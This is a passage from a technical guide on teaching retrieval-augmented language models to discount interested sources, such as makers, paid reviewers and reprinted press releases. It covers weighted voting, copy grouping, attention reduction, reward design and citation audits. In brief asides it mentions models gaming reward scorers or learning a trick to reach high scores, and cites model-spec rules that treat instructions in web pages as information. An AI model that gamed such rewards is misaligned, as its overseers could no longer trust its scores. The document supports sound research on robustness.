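1. The system separates its documents by source and prepares a set of fact-checking questions. The main tests used 200.
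2. The model answers each question separately from each source's documents. One program changes an answer to "I don't know" if the documents don't support it, and another groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the answer with the most total weight wins.
4. A source's reliability w is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, not counting "I don't know". Its new weight is v = N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources.
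5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 until the weights settle.

For each user question, the system consults the sources in order of reliability until four have provided an answer. It then takes a weighted vote among those four answers.

In one example, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* came back. Three of six sources gave no answer, two said November 2018 and one correctly said November 2017. Weighting the sources by estimated reliability selected 2017, whereas a simple majority would choose 2018. The two sources that said 2018 had reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, for weights of 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 in total. The source that said 2017 had a reliability of 0.89, for a weight of 4.34.

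Most of the tests used simulated sources. With nine sources, simple majority voting performed much worse once more than four of them were mostly false, while Reliability-Aware RAG still performed well. With 1,000 sources, stopping after four answers reduced the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, close to the 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 that came from fact-checkers' verdicts and the researchers' own checks.

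For interested sources, a single reliability figure has the same weakness as a fixed prior. If Halden answers 90 fact-checking questions about specifications correctly but gets all ten comparisons wrong, its reliability is 0.90, and its answer on "the most even espresso" would get nearly full weight. A developer should estimate reliability separately for each type of claim.

### When interested sources repeat one another

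Estimates of reliability based on agreement also fail when interested sources copy one claim. Suppose three shopping sites reprint Halden's press release, which is right about four specifications and wrong about six comparisons. Two laboratories have tested the machines independently and are right about all ten. The system estimates each source's reliability from these ten questions, counting the three reprints as either three votes or one. The table gives the votes on the six comparisons.

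| Stage | Three sites with the press release | Two laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes, first round | 3 | 2 |
| Estimated reliability | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Separate votes, second round | 12 | 2 |
| One vote for all copies, first round | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated reliability | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| One vote for all copies, second round | 1 | 8 |

When the three sites vote separately, they win every comparison, so the system rates them as perfect and the laboratories as poor, then gives the sites even more weight. Grouping the copies reverses the first result and makes the estimates correct.

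*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) found the same reversal among 13 AI agents answering exam questions. Six of the agents used the same weak model and were right less than half the time. A standard method that learns reliability from agreement scored 50.0%, while a simple majority vote scored 62.4%. The method's reliability estimates correlated negatively with the agents' true accuracy (−0.62). When all agents with the same underlying model shared one vote, the score rose to 71.6%. The study didn't test Reliability-Aware RAG, but that method relies on agreement in the same way.

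A system might instead try to recognise copies by their shared mistakes, as some older methods do. Berti-Equille shows that this is circular, because if the copies are in the majority, the system takes their answers as correct and finds no shared mistakes. When the study added agents that all gave the same wrong answer, grouping by shared mistakes scored about 46%, compared with about 86% for grouping by common origin.

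In random selections of agents where the largest group was also the most accurate, grouping lowered the score 84% of the time, usually by a few points. The system should therefore not group two web pages just because they agree. Two laboratories that measure the same tank will agree because they are both right, and the system should count both.

If only one laboratory had tested the machines, grouping would leave a tie between the laboratory and the press release. Halden's stake would have to break the tie, since Halden would have praised the Duo whether or not it deserved the praise.

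### Finding the copies and showing only one

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how common copying is and whether removing copies helps. The paper's program linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of the matches, most of the true copies came from news agencies or newspapers with the same owner.

They then gave models false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one story only lowered this to 82%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, accepted 64% of the false claims after one report but none after three copies with the note. It also rejected all the true claims that had the note, so it seems to have taken the note as a warning that the story was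 false.

Showing the model only the earliest report from each group worked better. In a test with real news articles, the researchers inserted a claim into each article and had a language model reword the copies of the false claims.

| Model | False claims accepted: all reports | False claims accepted: one per group | True claims accepted: all reports | True claims accepted: one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
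| phi4 | 67% | 14% | 51% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 | 62% | 9% | 34% | 24% |

Llama 3.2 lost more true claims because it had accepted many of them only after seeing them several times.

Ordinary duplicate detection found none of the reworded copies. The researchers' better test compares the names, dates, figures and quotations in a report with those in an earlier one, and classes the later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of them are new. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites but only 17% of articles with an ordinary shared source, such as two journalists' reports based on one press release. A hobbyist who adds a few remarks to Shopify's ranking would probably count as a separate source.

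### Reducing attention to suspect pages

When a language model processes a token, numbers called attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lowers these weights for text from pages with low credibility scores. The method doesn't require retraining the model, but it needs access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work through an ordinary API.

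CrAM first rescales the scores of the retrieved pages:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Deng and colleagues multiply the attention on each page's tokens by the rescaled score, then adjust the weights so they add up to one again. They do this only in the attention heads that contribute most to wrong answers, which they found using 100 practice questions.

The formula gives the lowest-scoring page zero attention in those heads, even if its score is close to the others. For example, scores of 10, 10 and 9 become 1, 1 and 0. A developer who wants selective discounting should use a fixed scale instead, so that a small difference in credibility has a small effect.

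Deng and colleagues gave models four good documents and one containing misinformation. These are the shares of exactly correct answers from Llama3-8B, using credibility scores from GPT-3.5.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 16.0% | 36.8% |
| Credibility scores in the prompt | 24.2% | 49.5% |
| Removing documents with low scores | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| CrAM | 30.7% | 62.2% |
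| Only the four good documents | 33.1% | 64.3% |

CrAM also did best with the two other models tested, but beat simple removal by only 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points. Putting scores in the prompt was less dependable. With Llama2-13B, it reduced the share of correct TriviaQA answers from 28.0% to 20.5%.

Later work found that CrAM's advantage did not carry over to harder questions. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on questions that require facts from more than one document. When a language model supplied the credibility scores, CrAM did worse than simple removal in seven of nine comparisons, tied in one and did better in one. Its largest deficit was 17.8% against 27.0% for removal. Putting the scores in the prompt worked about as well as removal, unlike in the 2024 tests. CAG, a 2024 model trained to read credibility labels, got at most 5.8% of answers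 exactly right, largely because it added long explanations.

Jiang and colleagues' own method splits documents into short statements and scores each one for credibility. With Llama3-8B, it beat removal by 1.7 to 6.5 points. This approach suits interested sources, because a maker's page mixes sound specifications with unsupported praise. But the scores in both studies come from a language model that checks for false statements. "The easiest way to start an online store" contains no clear factual error, so such a model might not give it a lower score. A developer would have to factor the source's stake into the score.

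### Answering, explaining a disagreement or declining

A system can also decide how firmly to answer. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, have a small model read each retrieved passage and give points to each candidate answer according to how strongly the passage supports it. If there are M candidates and candidate j gets eⱼ points out of a total of E, the passage's belief in that candidate and its uncertainty are

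belief in j = eⱼ / (E + M)

uncertainty = M / (E + M)

Suppose Halden's page gives 8 points to the Duo and a laboratory's page gives 8 points to a rival. With two candidates, each page has a belief of 0.8 in its own choice and an uncertainty of 0.2. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. EvidentialRAG adds 60% of the conflict to the uncertainty that the pages have in common:

combined uncertainty = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42

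The system answers directly if the uncertainty is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and otherwise declines to answer. Here it would explain that the two pages disagree.

If the search then adds a copy of Halden's page, the uncertainty falls to 0.22 and the system recommends the Duo outright. If the system instead combines the copy with Halden's page before it reads the laboratory's, the uncertainty is 0.47 and the system still explains the disagreement. A developer should therefore group copies before using this method.

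EvidentialRAG treats all passages as equally reliable, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that future work account for the source's credibility. An earlier example discounted a vendor's boast by about 96%. Applying the same discount to Halden's 8 points gives a combined uncertainty of 0.24, and the system recommends the laboratory's choice.

On questions with unreliable or contradictory evidence, 34.8% of EvidentialRAG's answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier method that checks the quality of retrieved passages. The share that properly explained a disagreement rose from 35.2% to 51.2%, and the share of cases in which the system declined to answer rose from 25.1% to 39.2%. EvidentialRAG took 1.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval, and Corrective RAG 2.9 times.

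These scores reward an answer for presenting both sides, which is the wrong goal when one side is an advertisement. Asking a model to be balanced also has little effect. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of claims in an answer that some retrieved documents support and others contradict. A lower share means the answer acknowledges more of the disagreement. The strongest request for balance reduced GPT-5.4-Mini's share only from 51.3% to 50.2%, and raised Qwen3-32B's from 53.9% to 55.8%.

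### Choosing a method

| Method | Extra cost per question | Error if the system wrongly suspects a page | Error if the system misses a stake | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the page | Almost none | Loses all its facts | Model reads the page without a warning | Nothing |
| Lower its rank | Almost none | May lose its facts | Page keeps its place | Different citations |
| Label it | About 30 tokens per passage | Model may reject a sound claim | Page looks independent | The label, if the answer repeats it |
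| Show one page per group of copies | Little, if the index stores the groups | Merges separate evidence | Copies count as confirmation | The number of separate sources, if the system reports it |
| Weighted vote | Several model calls | Gives a good source too little weight | Interested sources can win together | The votes, if the system reports them |
| Reduce attention | Little, but needs access to the model | Nearly ignores a good page | Page keeps the model's full attention | Nothing |
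| EvidentialRAG | 1.7 times the response time | Explains or declines when it could answer | Treats praise as evidence | An explanation or a refusal |

Most developers should first group copies, then rank the remaining pages with priors that depend on the type of claim and label those from interested sources. Grouping comes first because copies distort voting, EvidentialRAG and the model's own judgement. In the news test, grouping also lost true claims, by about two to ten points, so developers should measure this loss on their own system.

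Labels keep the maker's facts available and give the model information it can pass on to the user. Their effect varies widely between models, as the one-story note showed. The label should therefore state only the relationship, and the system prompt should explain how to use it. Voting is worthwhile mainly for questions with short factual answers and several independent sources. It is less suitable for questions like "which machine should I buy?", because sensible answers depend on the buyer's needs.

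Removing or demoting a source can also hide a mistake from the user. If the system leaves out Halden's page, the answer doesn't show that the page existed. A line such as "This comparison leaves out the maker's own page and two copies of it", with links, would let the user check what the system excluded.

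## Training a model to discount selectively

Changes to the search step control which pages a model reads, but not how much weight it gives them. Prompting for more scrutiny helps only some models and often makes them discount sound claims too. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that larger models in the Gemma and Llama families were mostly no better than smaller ones at ignoring bad sources. A developer who can train the model can instead reward it for giving each claim the right weight.

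Researchers have trained models to use credibility labels, look for independent evidence and state where an answer came from. None of these studies labeled who gains from a claim, but a developer can adapt their methods.

### What developers ask of their models

Training starts from a description of the behaviour the developer wants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from application developers, then those from users. Search results and other tool outputs have no authority, so the model should ignore a web page's instruction to recommend a product unless someone with authority has told it to follow that page. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an exception in which a model may treat relevant tool outputs as having some authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

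The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar rule that Claude should treat instructions in search results as information, not commands. Its guidance on what to believe is that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites.

A model could follow all these rules and still repeat Shopify's ranking of itself. The ranking contains no command, and Shopify's website is neither low-quality nor unreliable about prices. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company has also committed to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That commitment covers OpenAI's own interests, but not those of the people who write the pages.

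In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance could help when a user asks how to move to Shopify "since it's the easiest platform", but a rule about sources with a stake in the claim would have to be more specific. A developer might write: "Consider who gains if the reader believes this claim. If the source would probably make the claim even if it were false, give it little weight. If customers or a regulator could easily catch a false claim, use it normally."

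A developer needs training examples and tests as well as a written rule, because a model may not fully follow the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec.

### Fine-tuning on credibility labels

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to use a credibility label attached to each document. They call the method Credibility-aware Generation, or CAG, and made the training data in three steps:

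1. A search program scores how well each document or sentence matches a question, then labels it high, medium or low.
2. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labelled text and the correct answer. It writes an explanation of the answer that takes the labels into account.
3. The explanation replaces the original answer in the training data, and the model learns to produce it from the question and the labelled text.

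The second step avoids a common problem with AI-written training data. GPT-3.5 made limited use of the labels when it had to find the answer itself, but it could write a suitable explanation once it had the answer. Someone training a model to discount sources with a stake in the claim could likewise give the writing model the correct discount and ask it only for the reasoning.

Pan and colleagues report using about 15,000 examples, though their breakdown by dataset adds up to 27,440. They tested the trained models on several sets of questions, including HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one document. In the time-sensitive set, 80% of the documents were outdated or irrelevant. The news set used multiple-choice questions with four options, and 75% of its articles were fake. The table gives the share of correct answers.

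| Model | HotpotQA | Time-sensitive | Polluted news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B without labels | 28.0% | 43.3% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B with labels | 37.6% | 48.6% | 21.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on the original answers, then given labels | 37.2% | 58.9% | 38.3% |
| CAG-7B | 50.9% | 82.6% | 44.2% |
| ChatGPT with labels and a request to reason about them | 46.0% | 80.6% | 45.0% |

CAG-7B's training labels measured only relevance. In the time-sensitive test, the labels also depended on the document's age, and in the news test they depended on the source's reliability. The model still benefited from the labels in these tests, so training on one kind of label may help a model use another. This is encouraging for a developer who has many relevance labels but few records of who paid for a page.

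The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the labels, because the model in the third row was trained without labels or explanations. ChatGPT did about as well as CAG-7B on two of the three tests without fine-tuning, so some of the benefit may come from writing out reasoning about each document.

The labels were also simpler to use than a record of stakes would be. Every fake article had low source reliability, so the model lost nothing by distrusting the fakes. But a model that treated "written by the maker" the way CAG treats "low credibility" would discount the maker's specifications along with its praise.

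Label errors considerably reduced CAG's performance. When Pan and colleagues gave CAG-7B perfect labels for MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several documents, its score rose from 34.0% to 62.6%. Better provenance metadata could therefore help as much as more training.

In the later tests by Jiang and colleagues, CAG gave very few exactly correct answers because its explanations were long. A developer who copies the method should also include short answers in the training data.

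### What models learn about sources in pretraining

A model may learn during pretraining which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a small version of this in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2024). They invented aliases for famous people and trained models on statements about who each alias referred to, each marked with one of two random strings. Statements with the first string agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, and those with the second did not.

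The researchers then trained the models on statements about new aliases, without any questions to show which statements were right. When the researchers later asked about these aliases, the models relied more on the statements that carried the reliable string, though nobody had told them what the strings meant. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

This result concerns what a model stores during training, and a model might weigh a page it has just retrieved quite differently. Each string's reliability was also the same for every statement. On the web, a model could learn to trust a manufacturer that is right about thousands of specifications, then extend that trust to the manufacturer's comparisons with rival products. Giving each source a single prior causes the same problem.

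Other researchers have added real source information to pretraining data. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web address in front of its text. They left the addresses out of the last part of training so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way used 33% less data to match the performance of one trained normally.

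Adding an address to the prompt could also change the finished model's output. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved its performance on general-knowledge questions. If a model responds to how trustworthy an address sounds, a vendor can exploit this by registering one that sounds trustworthy. A developer who trains on addresses should therefore pair them with ownership records, so that the model also learns who runs each site.

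*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) gave documents identifiers and trained models to cite the document that a remembered fact came from. This could help with praise that a model learned in pretraining. Notes on retrieved pages don't help there, because the model may repeat the praise without retrieving anything.

### Rewarding independent evidence

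Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score often depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model consulted two laboratories or read the same press release twice.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed a correctness check. They found that 33.2% of the answers cited several pages whose evidence came from a single origin.

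Their scoring method asks up to six questions about an answer and the pages it used:

| Layer | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cite an existing, relevant page for its main claim |
| 2 | Cite at least two pages that support the claim |
| 3 | Draw this support from at least two independent origins |
| 4 | Acknowledge any real conflict between the sources |
| 5 | Keep the sources' qualifications if they agree, or state which source supports which side if they don't |
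| 6 | Settle a conflict by weighing authority, date and consistency, or explain why it can't |

The score is the number of the first layer the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all. Layer 6 applies only when the sources conflict.

Layer 3 counts origins instead of websites, so several reprints of one press release count once.

The researchers needed a scorer that used little enough compute to run on every training answer, so they trained small models. Natural answers rarely reached the later layers, so they rewrote answers, and added documents where necessary, to produce examples of every outcome. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the right score 38.3% of the time before training. Training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised this to 54.7%, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 73.5%, and using the two in sequence raised it to 83.9%.

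They then used this scorer to train Qwen3-8B. The retrieved pages stayed fixed, and the reward was (score − 1)/6, with nothing added for correctness. On 512 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score for the answers rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

Much of this gain came from fewer answers failing the first layer. Before training, 186 failed, usually because a claim had no proper citation, and afterwards only 20 did. Among the answers that passed, the average rose from 3.88 to 4.32. If that average had stayed at 3.88, the drop in failures would still have produced about two-thirds of the total gain.

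Independence also improved, but by less. Of the answers that reached layer 3, 43% failed it before training and 35% afterwards. Some of these failures were unavoidable because the retrieved pages all had the same origin. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the training made answers more accurate, and their data came mainly from Chinese questions to one service.

### What the six layers miss about stakes

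Suppose an answer recommends Halden's Duo espresso machine and cites Halden's product page and the review that Halden paid Dana Reyes to write. Reyes tested the machine herself, so layer 3 would probably treat her evidence as independent. The two sources agree, so layer 6 doesn't apply. The answer can score 7 even though Halden paid for all the evidence it cites.

When sources conflict, the instructions for layer 6 rank official documents first, then independent research institutions, credible media, corporate communications and personal blogs. On the quality of the Duo's espresso, this ranking puts Halden above an unpaid hobbyist who has tested it. A model trained on this reward could learn to side with the maker in the cases where the maker's word is the weakest evidence.

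A developer could fix both faults with the provenance record. When a company has a stake in a claim, layer 3 would count all the sources it paid for as a single origin. Layer 6 would rank sources by their stake in that claim as well as their authority. The developer should also apply layer 6 when the sources agree, because two competing affiliates can both exaggerate the benefits of upgrading.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a check on the reward. If all the support in the retrieved pages has one origin, no honest answer can score above 3, so any higher score means the scorer made an error or the model has learned a trick. A similar ceiling applies to stakes. If only Halden praises the Duo's espresso, no honest answer should be very confident that the praise is deserved.

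### Rewarding a truthful declaration of source

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, trained models to declare what an answer is based on. When the model searches, SOAR also puts the same query to the model with nothing else in its context, to obtain what it remembers. The search results and the memory then appear side by side. The model declares which of the two it is using, and the reward has three parts:

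- The main reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- A format reward encourages the model to follow the required structure.
- A consistency reward applies if the answer matches the information in the declared source.

Across seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-3B trained with SOAR averaged 41.4% correct, compared with 38.6% for the best earlier training method. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged whether the models' reasoning had any basis in the information they were given. It found none in 16.0% of cases with Search-R1, an earlier method, and in about 4% with SOAR.

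SOAR distinguishes only between retrieved text and the model's memory, so a model that repeats Halden's praise and declares "search results" as its source would earn the consistency reward. A developer could adapt the method by requiring a more specific declaration, such as "maker", "reviewer paid by the maker", "rival", "independent tester" or "unknown", which a program would then compare with the provenance record.

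This reward would be easy to compute, because it doesn't require knowing which machine is best. But a model could correctly label the source "maker" and then recommend the Duo based only on the maker's claim. The developer also has to base the reward on how much weight the model gives the claim.

### One page with six authors

The training examples can be matched sets, in which the same text appears several times and only the information about its author changes. For example, one text reads: "The Duo makes the most even espresso of any machine under $700. Its tank holds two litres." A second version says that the Duo does *not* make the most even espresso. Before reading either version, the model should assign a probability of 30% to each claim in the first version.

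The table gives the target probabilities after reading, calculated with Bayes' rule from invented rates like those in the laptop example. A reviewer paid by Halden is assumed to praise the Duo 95% of the time if it deserves the praise and 60% of the time if it doesn't. For the last row, 30% of reviewers of the kind described there are assumed to be secretly paid by Halden.

| Note about the author | Duo is the most even, after praise | Duo is the most even, after criticism | Tank holds two litres |
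|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with no connection to any maker | 79% | 5% | 89% |
| Halden | 32% | 4% | 89% |
| Reviewer paid by Halden | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Reviewer who earns the same commission on every machine | 79% | 5% | 89% |
| Halden's main rival | 81% | 28% | 89% |
| Reviewer, with no information about payment | 61% | 5% | 89% |

The writing is the same in every row, so the model can't reach these targets by judging it. Discounting anyone who earns money won't work either, because the reviewer with equal commissions gets the same targets as the unconnected one.

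Halden's rival loses sales by praising Halden's Duo, so its praise is slightly better evidence than an independent reviewer's. Its criticism is nearly worthless as evidence. A model that has learned only to "discount companies" will wrongly discount the rival's praise and Halden's statements against its own interest.

The tank column has the same target for every author because customers can easily check the tank, so training on this column penalises blanket scepticism. The last row trains the model not to treat a missing record as proof of independence.

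### Keeping true claims in the data

The matched sets also need to record whether the praised machine really was the most even. Suppose the developer invents 1,000 machines, 300 of which are the most even in their class. At the rates above, the makers would praise 297 of those 300 and 630 of the other 700. The training data would contain 927 makers' claims, and 297 of them (32%) would be true.

Training only on false claims would teach the model to treat a maker's praise as proof that the claim is false. An even split between true and false claims would also be wrong, because it would teach the model to raise its estimate that the praise is deserved from 30% to 50% whenever a maker praises its own machine. The right proportion depends on how many machines deserve the praise and how often makers praise machines that don't.

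The model can't already have an opinion of invented machines, but the developer has to guess how often claims about them should be true. The developer should therefore add real products with laboratory results that the model hasn't seen, and real drug trials whose outcomes regulators have recorded. The developer can then correct the guesses by checking how often the claims in these real cases were true.

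Constructed examples can also contain superficial cues that reveal the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that a simple rule based on date format, clean text and length identified 90.5% of the documents they had added, with no false positives. They fixed this by matching each added document's format to that of its neighbours, placing it at random and adding the same number of documents to every example. In early data, about 81% of the answers that failed layer 6 used emphatic language, so a scorer could have learned to penalise tone instead of bad judgement, and the researchers began requiring a neutral tone.

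A developer building matched sets should take the same precautions. If all the notes about makers are longer than the others, the model may learn to respond to length. The sets should also vary how the stake appears, with an explicit note in some and only a disclosure, a commission link or the maker's web address in others.

### Rewarding the right change in confidence

The developer can ask the model for a probability p that the claim is true and compare it with the outcome y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

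reward = 1 − (p − y)²

The model's average reward is highest when it gives the true frequency. The next table compares three ways of answering after praise from an independent reviewer or from the maker.

| Behaviour | Average reward, independent reviewer | Average reward, maker | Overall, with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 79% for both | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Answers 32% for both | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
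| Answers 79% for the reviewer and 32% for the maker | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

When equal numbers of training examples come from each type of source, a model that believes every source earns the same reward as one that doubts every source, and a model that discounts selectively earns more than either. If three-quarters of the examples came from makers, doubting every source would earn 0.74 and trusting every source would earn 0.63, so the model would learn blanket doubt more easily. The developer can safely balance the number of examples from each type of source, as long as the share of true claims within each type stays realistic.

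Single outcomes are a noisy training signal. When the maker's claim turns out to be true, a model that correctly answered 32% scores only 0.54, while one that trusted the claim too much scores 0.96. For invented products, the developer can replace y with the target probability from the table, so that every example rewards the right answer. Real products have unknown targets, so they still require outcomes. Igoe and colleagues' specially trained version of Qwen changed its beliefs by close to the right amount, which suggests that models can learn this.

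Users seldom ask for probabilities, and a model might learn to state the right number without using it in its advice. Some training examples should therefore require the model to recommend one of two machines. The developer can give each machine one favourable review, swap which maker paid for its machine's review, and reward the model for recommending the machine with the higher target probability.

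Zhao and colleagues' results favour teaching in two stages, where the model first imitates explanations written with the target in view, then practises with the reward. Testing should use kinds of stake absent from training. If the training covered product makers and affiliates, the test could cover sponsored drug trials and campaign websites.

### How the training can go wrong

**The model learns to treat commercial claims as false.** This can easily happen if the developer collects examples from regulators' cases against misleading advertisements, because almost every claim from a source with a stake in those cases is false. The model's overall score may even improve, since distrusting such claims is often correct. But its results get worse in the tank column, where it starts to discount the maker's specifications, and in the row for equal commissions.

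**The model learns only the disclosure phrases.** Suppose the developer finds paid reviews by searching for "we may earn a commission". Reviews that hide a payment then end up labeled as independent, and the model learns to trust them. It would discount reviewers who disclose payments, so they would benefit from removing the notice.

Commission links and payment records can reveal some of the hidden payments. The developer can then delete the disclosure from half of the paid reviews. If another clue remains, such as a payment from Halden in the provenance record, the target for the Duo stays at 40%. If no clue remains, the target should be 61%, as for an unknown reviewer, because a target of 40% would require the model to guess at information it wasn't given. Some pages should also include a disclosure about an unrelated product, which should not change the model's estimate for the Duo.

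Many developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well with it. If these raters trust sources with a stake in the claim too much, as people often do, the language model scores highest by making the same mistake. Hiring more raters won't correct this, because they err in the same direction.

An AI judge can have the same fault, especially if its instructions rank a company above a hobbyist regardless of the claim. Measured outcomes should therefore determine the reward for belief wherever they exist. Raters are more useful for judging clarity and helpfulness. If they must also judge how far an answer trusts a source, they should first see the provenance record and the target probability.

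## Scoring whether answers treat interested parties as authorities

During training, a developer can ask a model for a probability and compare it with the right one, but ordinary answers don't contain probabilities. Someone who asks which espresso machine to buy gets a few paragraphs, a recommendation and some links, and a judge has to work out from these whether the model took Halden's word for the quality of its Duo. No published scoring method measures this fully, but several measure part of it.

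### Judging one source in one answer

Zhou and colleagues designed an audit that uses four judgements to find answers that adopt a source's claim but omit a relationship that matters to the claim. Each record covers one answer's use of one source for one question, so an answer with six sources needs six records.

The evidence for the relationship has to be something another person could find again, such as an ownership record, a sponsorship disclosure or an affiliate record. The auditor may use a gushing tone or a high search ranking to decide where to look, but neither proves a relationship. The auditor has to cite a passage in a saved copy for each judgement. If Halden buys a blog next month, the auditor creates a new version of the record and leaves the old one unchanged. If a search finds no relationship, the auditor records "no observed relation".

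So far, Zhou and colleagues have tested only the logic of their scoring program. Four judgements, each marked yes, no or unresolved, give 81 combinations. One counts as an omission, 15 do not, and 65 are unresolved. The program classified all 81 correctly and rejected 192 records with deliberate faults. Nobody has yet labelled a real answer, so there are no measurements of how often judges agree or how common omissions are.

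A citation check can't replace this audit. A rule that passes every answer supported by its source gives the same result as the formula on 15 of the 16 resolved combinations, but it gives the wrong result on the only omission.

The strict rule on missing evidence leaves some cases unresolved even when the available judgements could settle them. For example, an answer that ignores Halden's praise has omitted nothing important, whoever owns the page. A program that closed such cases early would resolve 66 combinations instead of 16. All 50 extra combinations would be negative, though, because proving an omission still takes all four judgements, so omissions would look rarer among the resolved cases than they really are. A team that closes cases early should therefore publish the number of unresolved cases next to the number of omissions.

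### Suitable publishers with a stake

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, scored real answers on a large scale. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, choosing subjects where businesses have a reason to influence the answers, and put them to ten models from five providers. They then downloaded the cited pages they could reach. That left 761,495 citations, each of which GPT-4o mini helped to score from 1 to 5 in three ways, with 1 and 2 counting as failures:

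- Fidelity is whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. 30.6% of citations failed.
- Suitability is whether that type of publisher is credible on the page's subject. 27.1% failed.
- Alignment is whether the page's purpose fits the question. 5.1% failed.

In most fidelity failures, the page did not contain the claim at all (24.5% of citations). In another 6.1% of citations, the claim came from a different context. Sentences that overstated the source (7.1%) or reversed its conclusion (1.1%) passed because they scored above 2.

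The suitability score comes from a fixed table, which 100 specialists checked. These are four of its ten rows.

| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Technical | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Shopping and travel | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

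The table reflects a source's stake in a claim only in subjects where companies as a group score badly, such as medicine. In shopping and travel, no source can fail. On a technical subject, Halden's own page passes with a 3, while an unpaid hobbyist's blog fails with a 2. Even in medicine, a drug company's trial of its own drug gets a 5 if a journal publishes it.

The alignment score has a category for pages that exist to promote something, but it penalises them on the wrong questions. A promotional page scores 1 for a factual question and 3 for a comparison. Halden's product page would therefore fail when the user asks how much water the Duo holds, but pass when the user asks which machine is best.

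The results confirm that suitability measures something other than reliance on interested parties. The suitability failure rate was 8.0% for GPT-5 and 33.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, but companies supplied similar shares of their citations (21.2% and 24.4%, respectively). The two models differed mainly in how often they cited official bodies instead of blogs.

GPT-4o mini agreed well with people on these labels, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.80 and 0.86 on samples of 200 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that a model can reliably tell a company page from a forum, but not that it can judge whether a company's ownership matters to a claim.

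Seo and colleagues attribute 88% to 96% of the variance in citation quality to the provider. Models from the same provider did have similar averages, probably because they share a search system that determines which pages are available. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on fidelity far less often than its ordinary one (18.0% compared with 34.1%), but about as often on suitability.

However, the 88% to 96% covers only the differences between the ten models' average scores. Across individual citations, the study's sums of squares imply that the provider explains about 7% of the variation in fidelity, 4% in suitability and less than 1% in alignment. The study also can't separate the effect of the search system from that of other things a provider's models have in common, such as their training. Part of the fidelity gap may come from the method, because the researchers took the two sentences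 before a citation marker for some providers and a ready-made block of text for others.

A judge needs to see the sources. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

### When the sources disagree

Many questions require choosing between sources, and scoring each citation separately doesn't capture that choice. Cattan and colleagues built their benchmark for this problem. It has 458 questions with about nine search results each, and human annotators labelled how the results differ. A program checks whether the search results support the answer's sentences, whether the answer is correct where a single correct answer exists, and whether it handles the disagreement properly.

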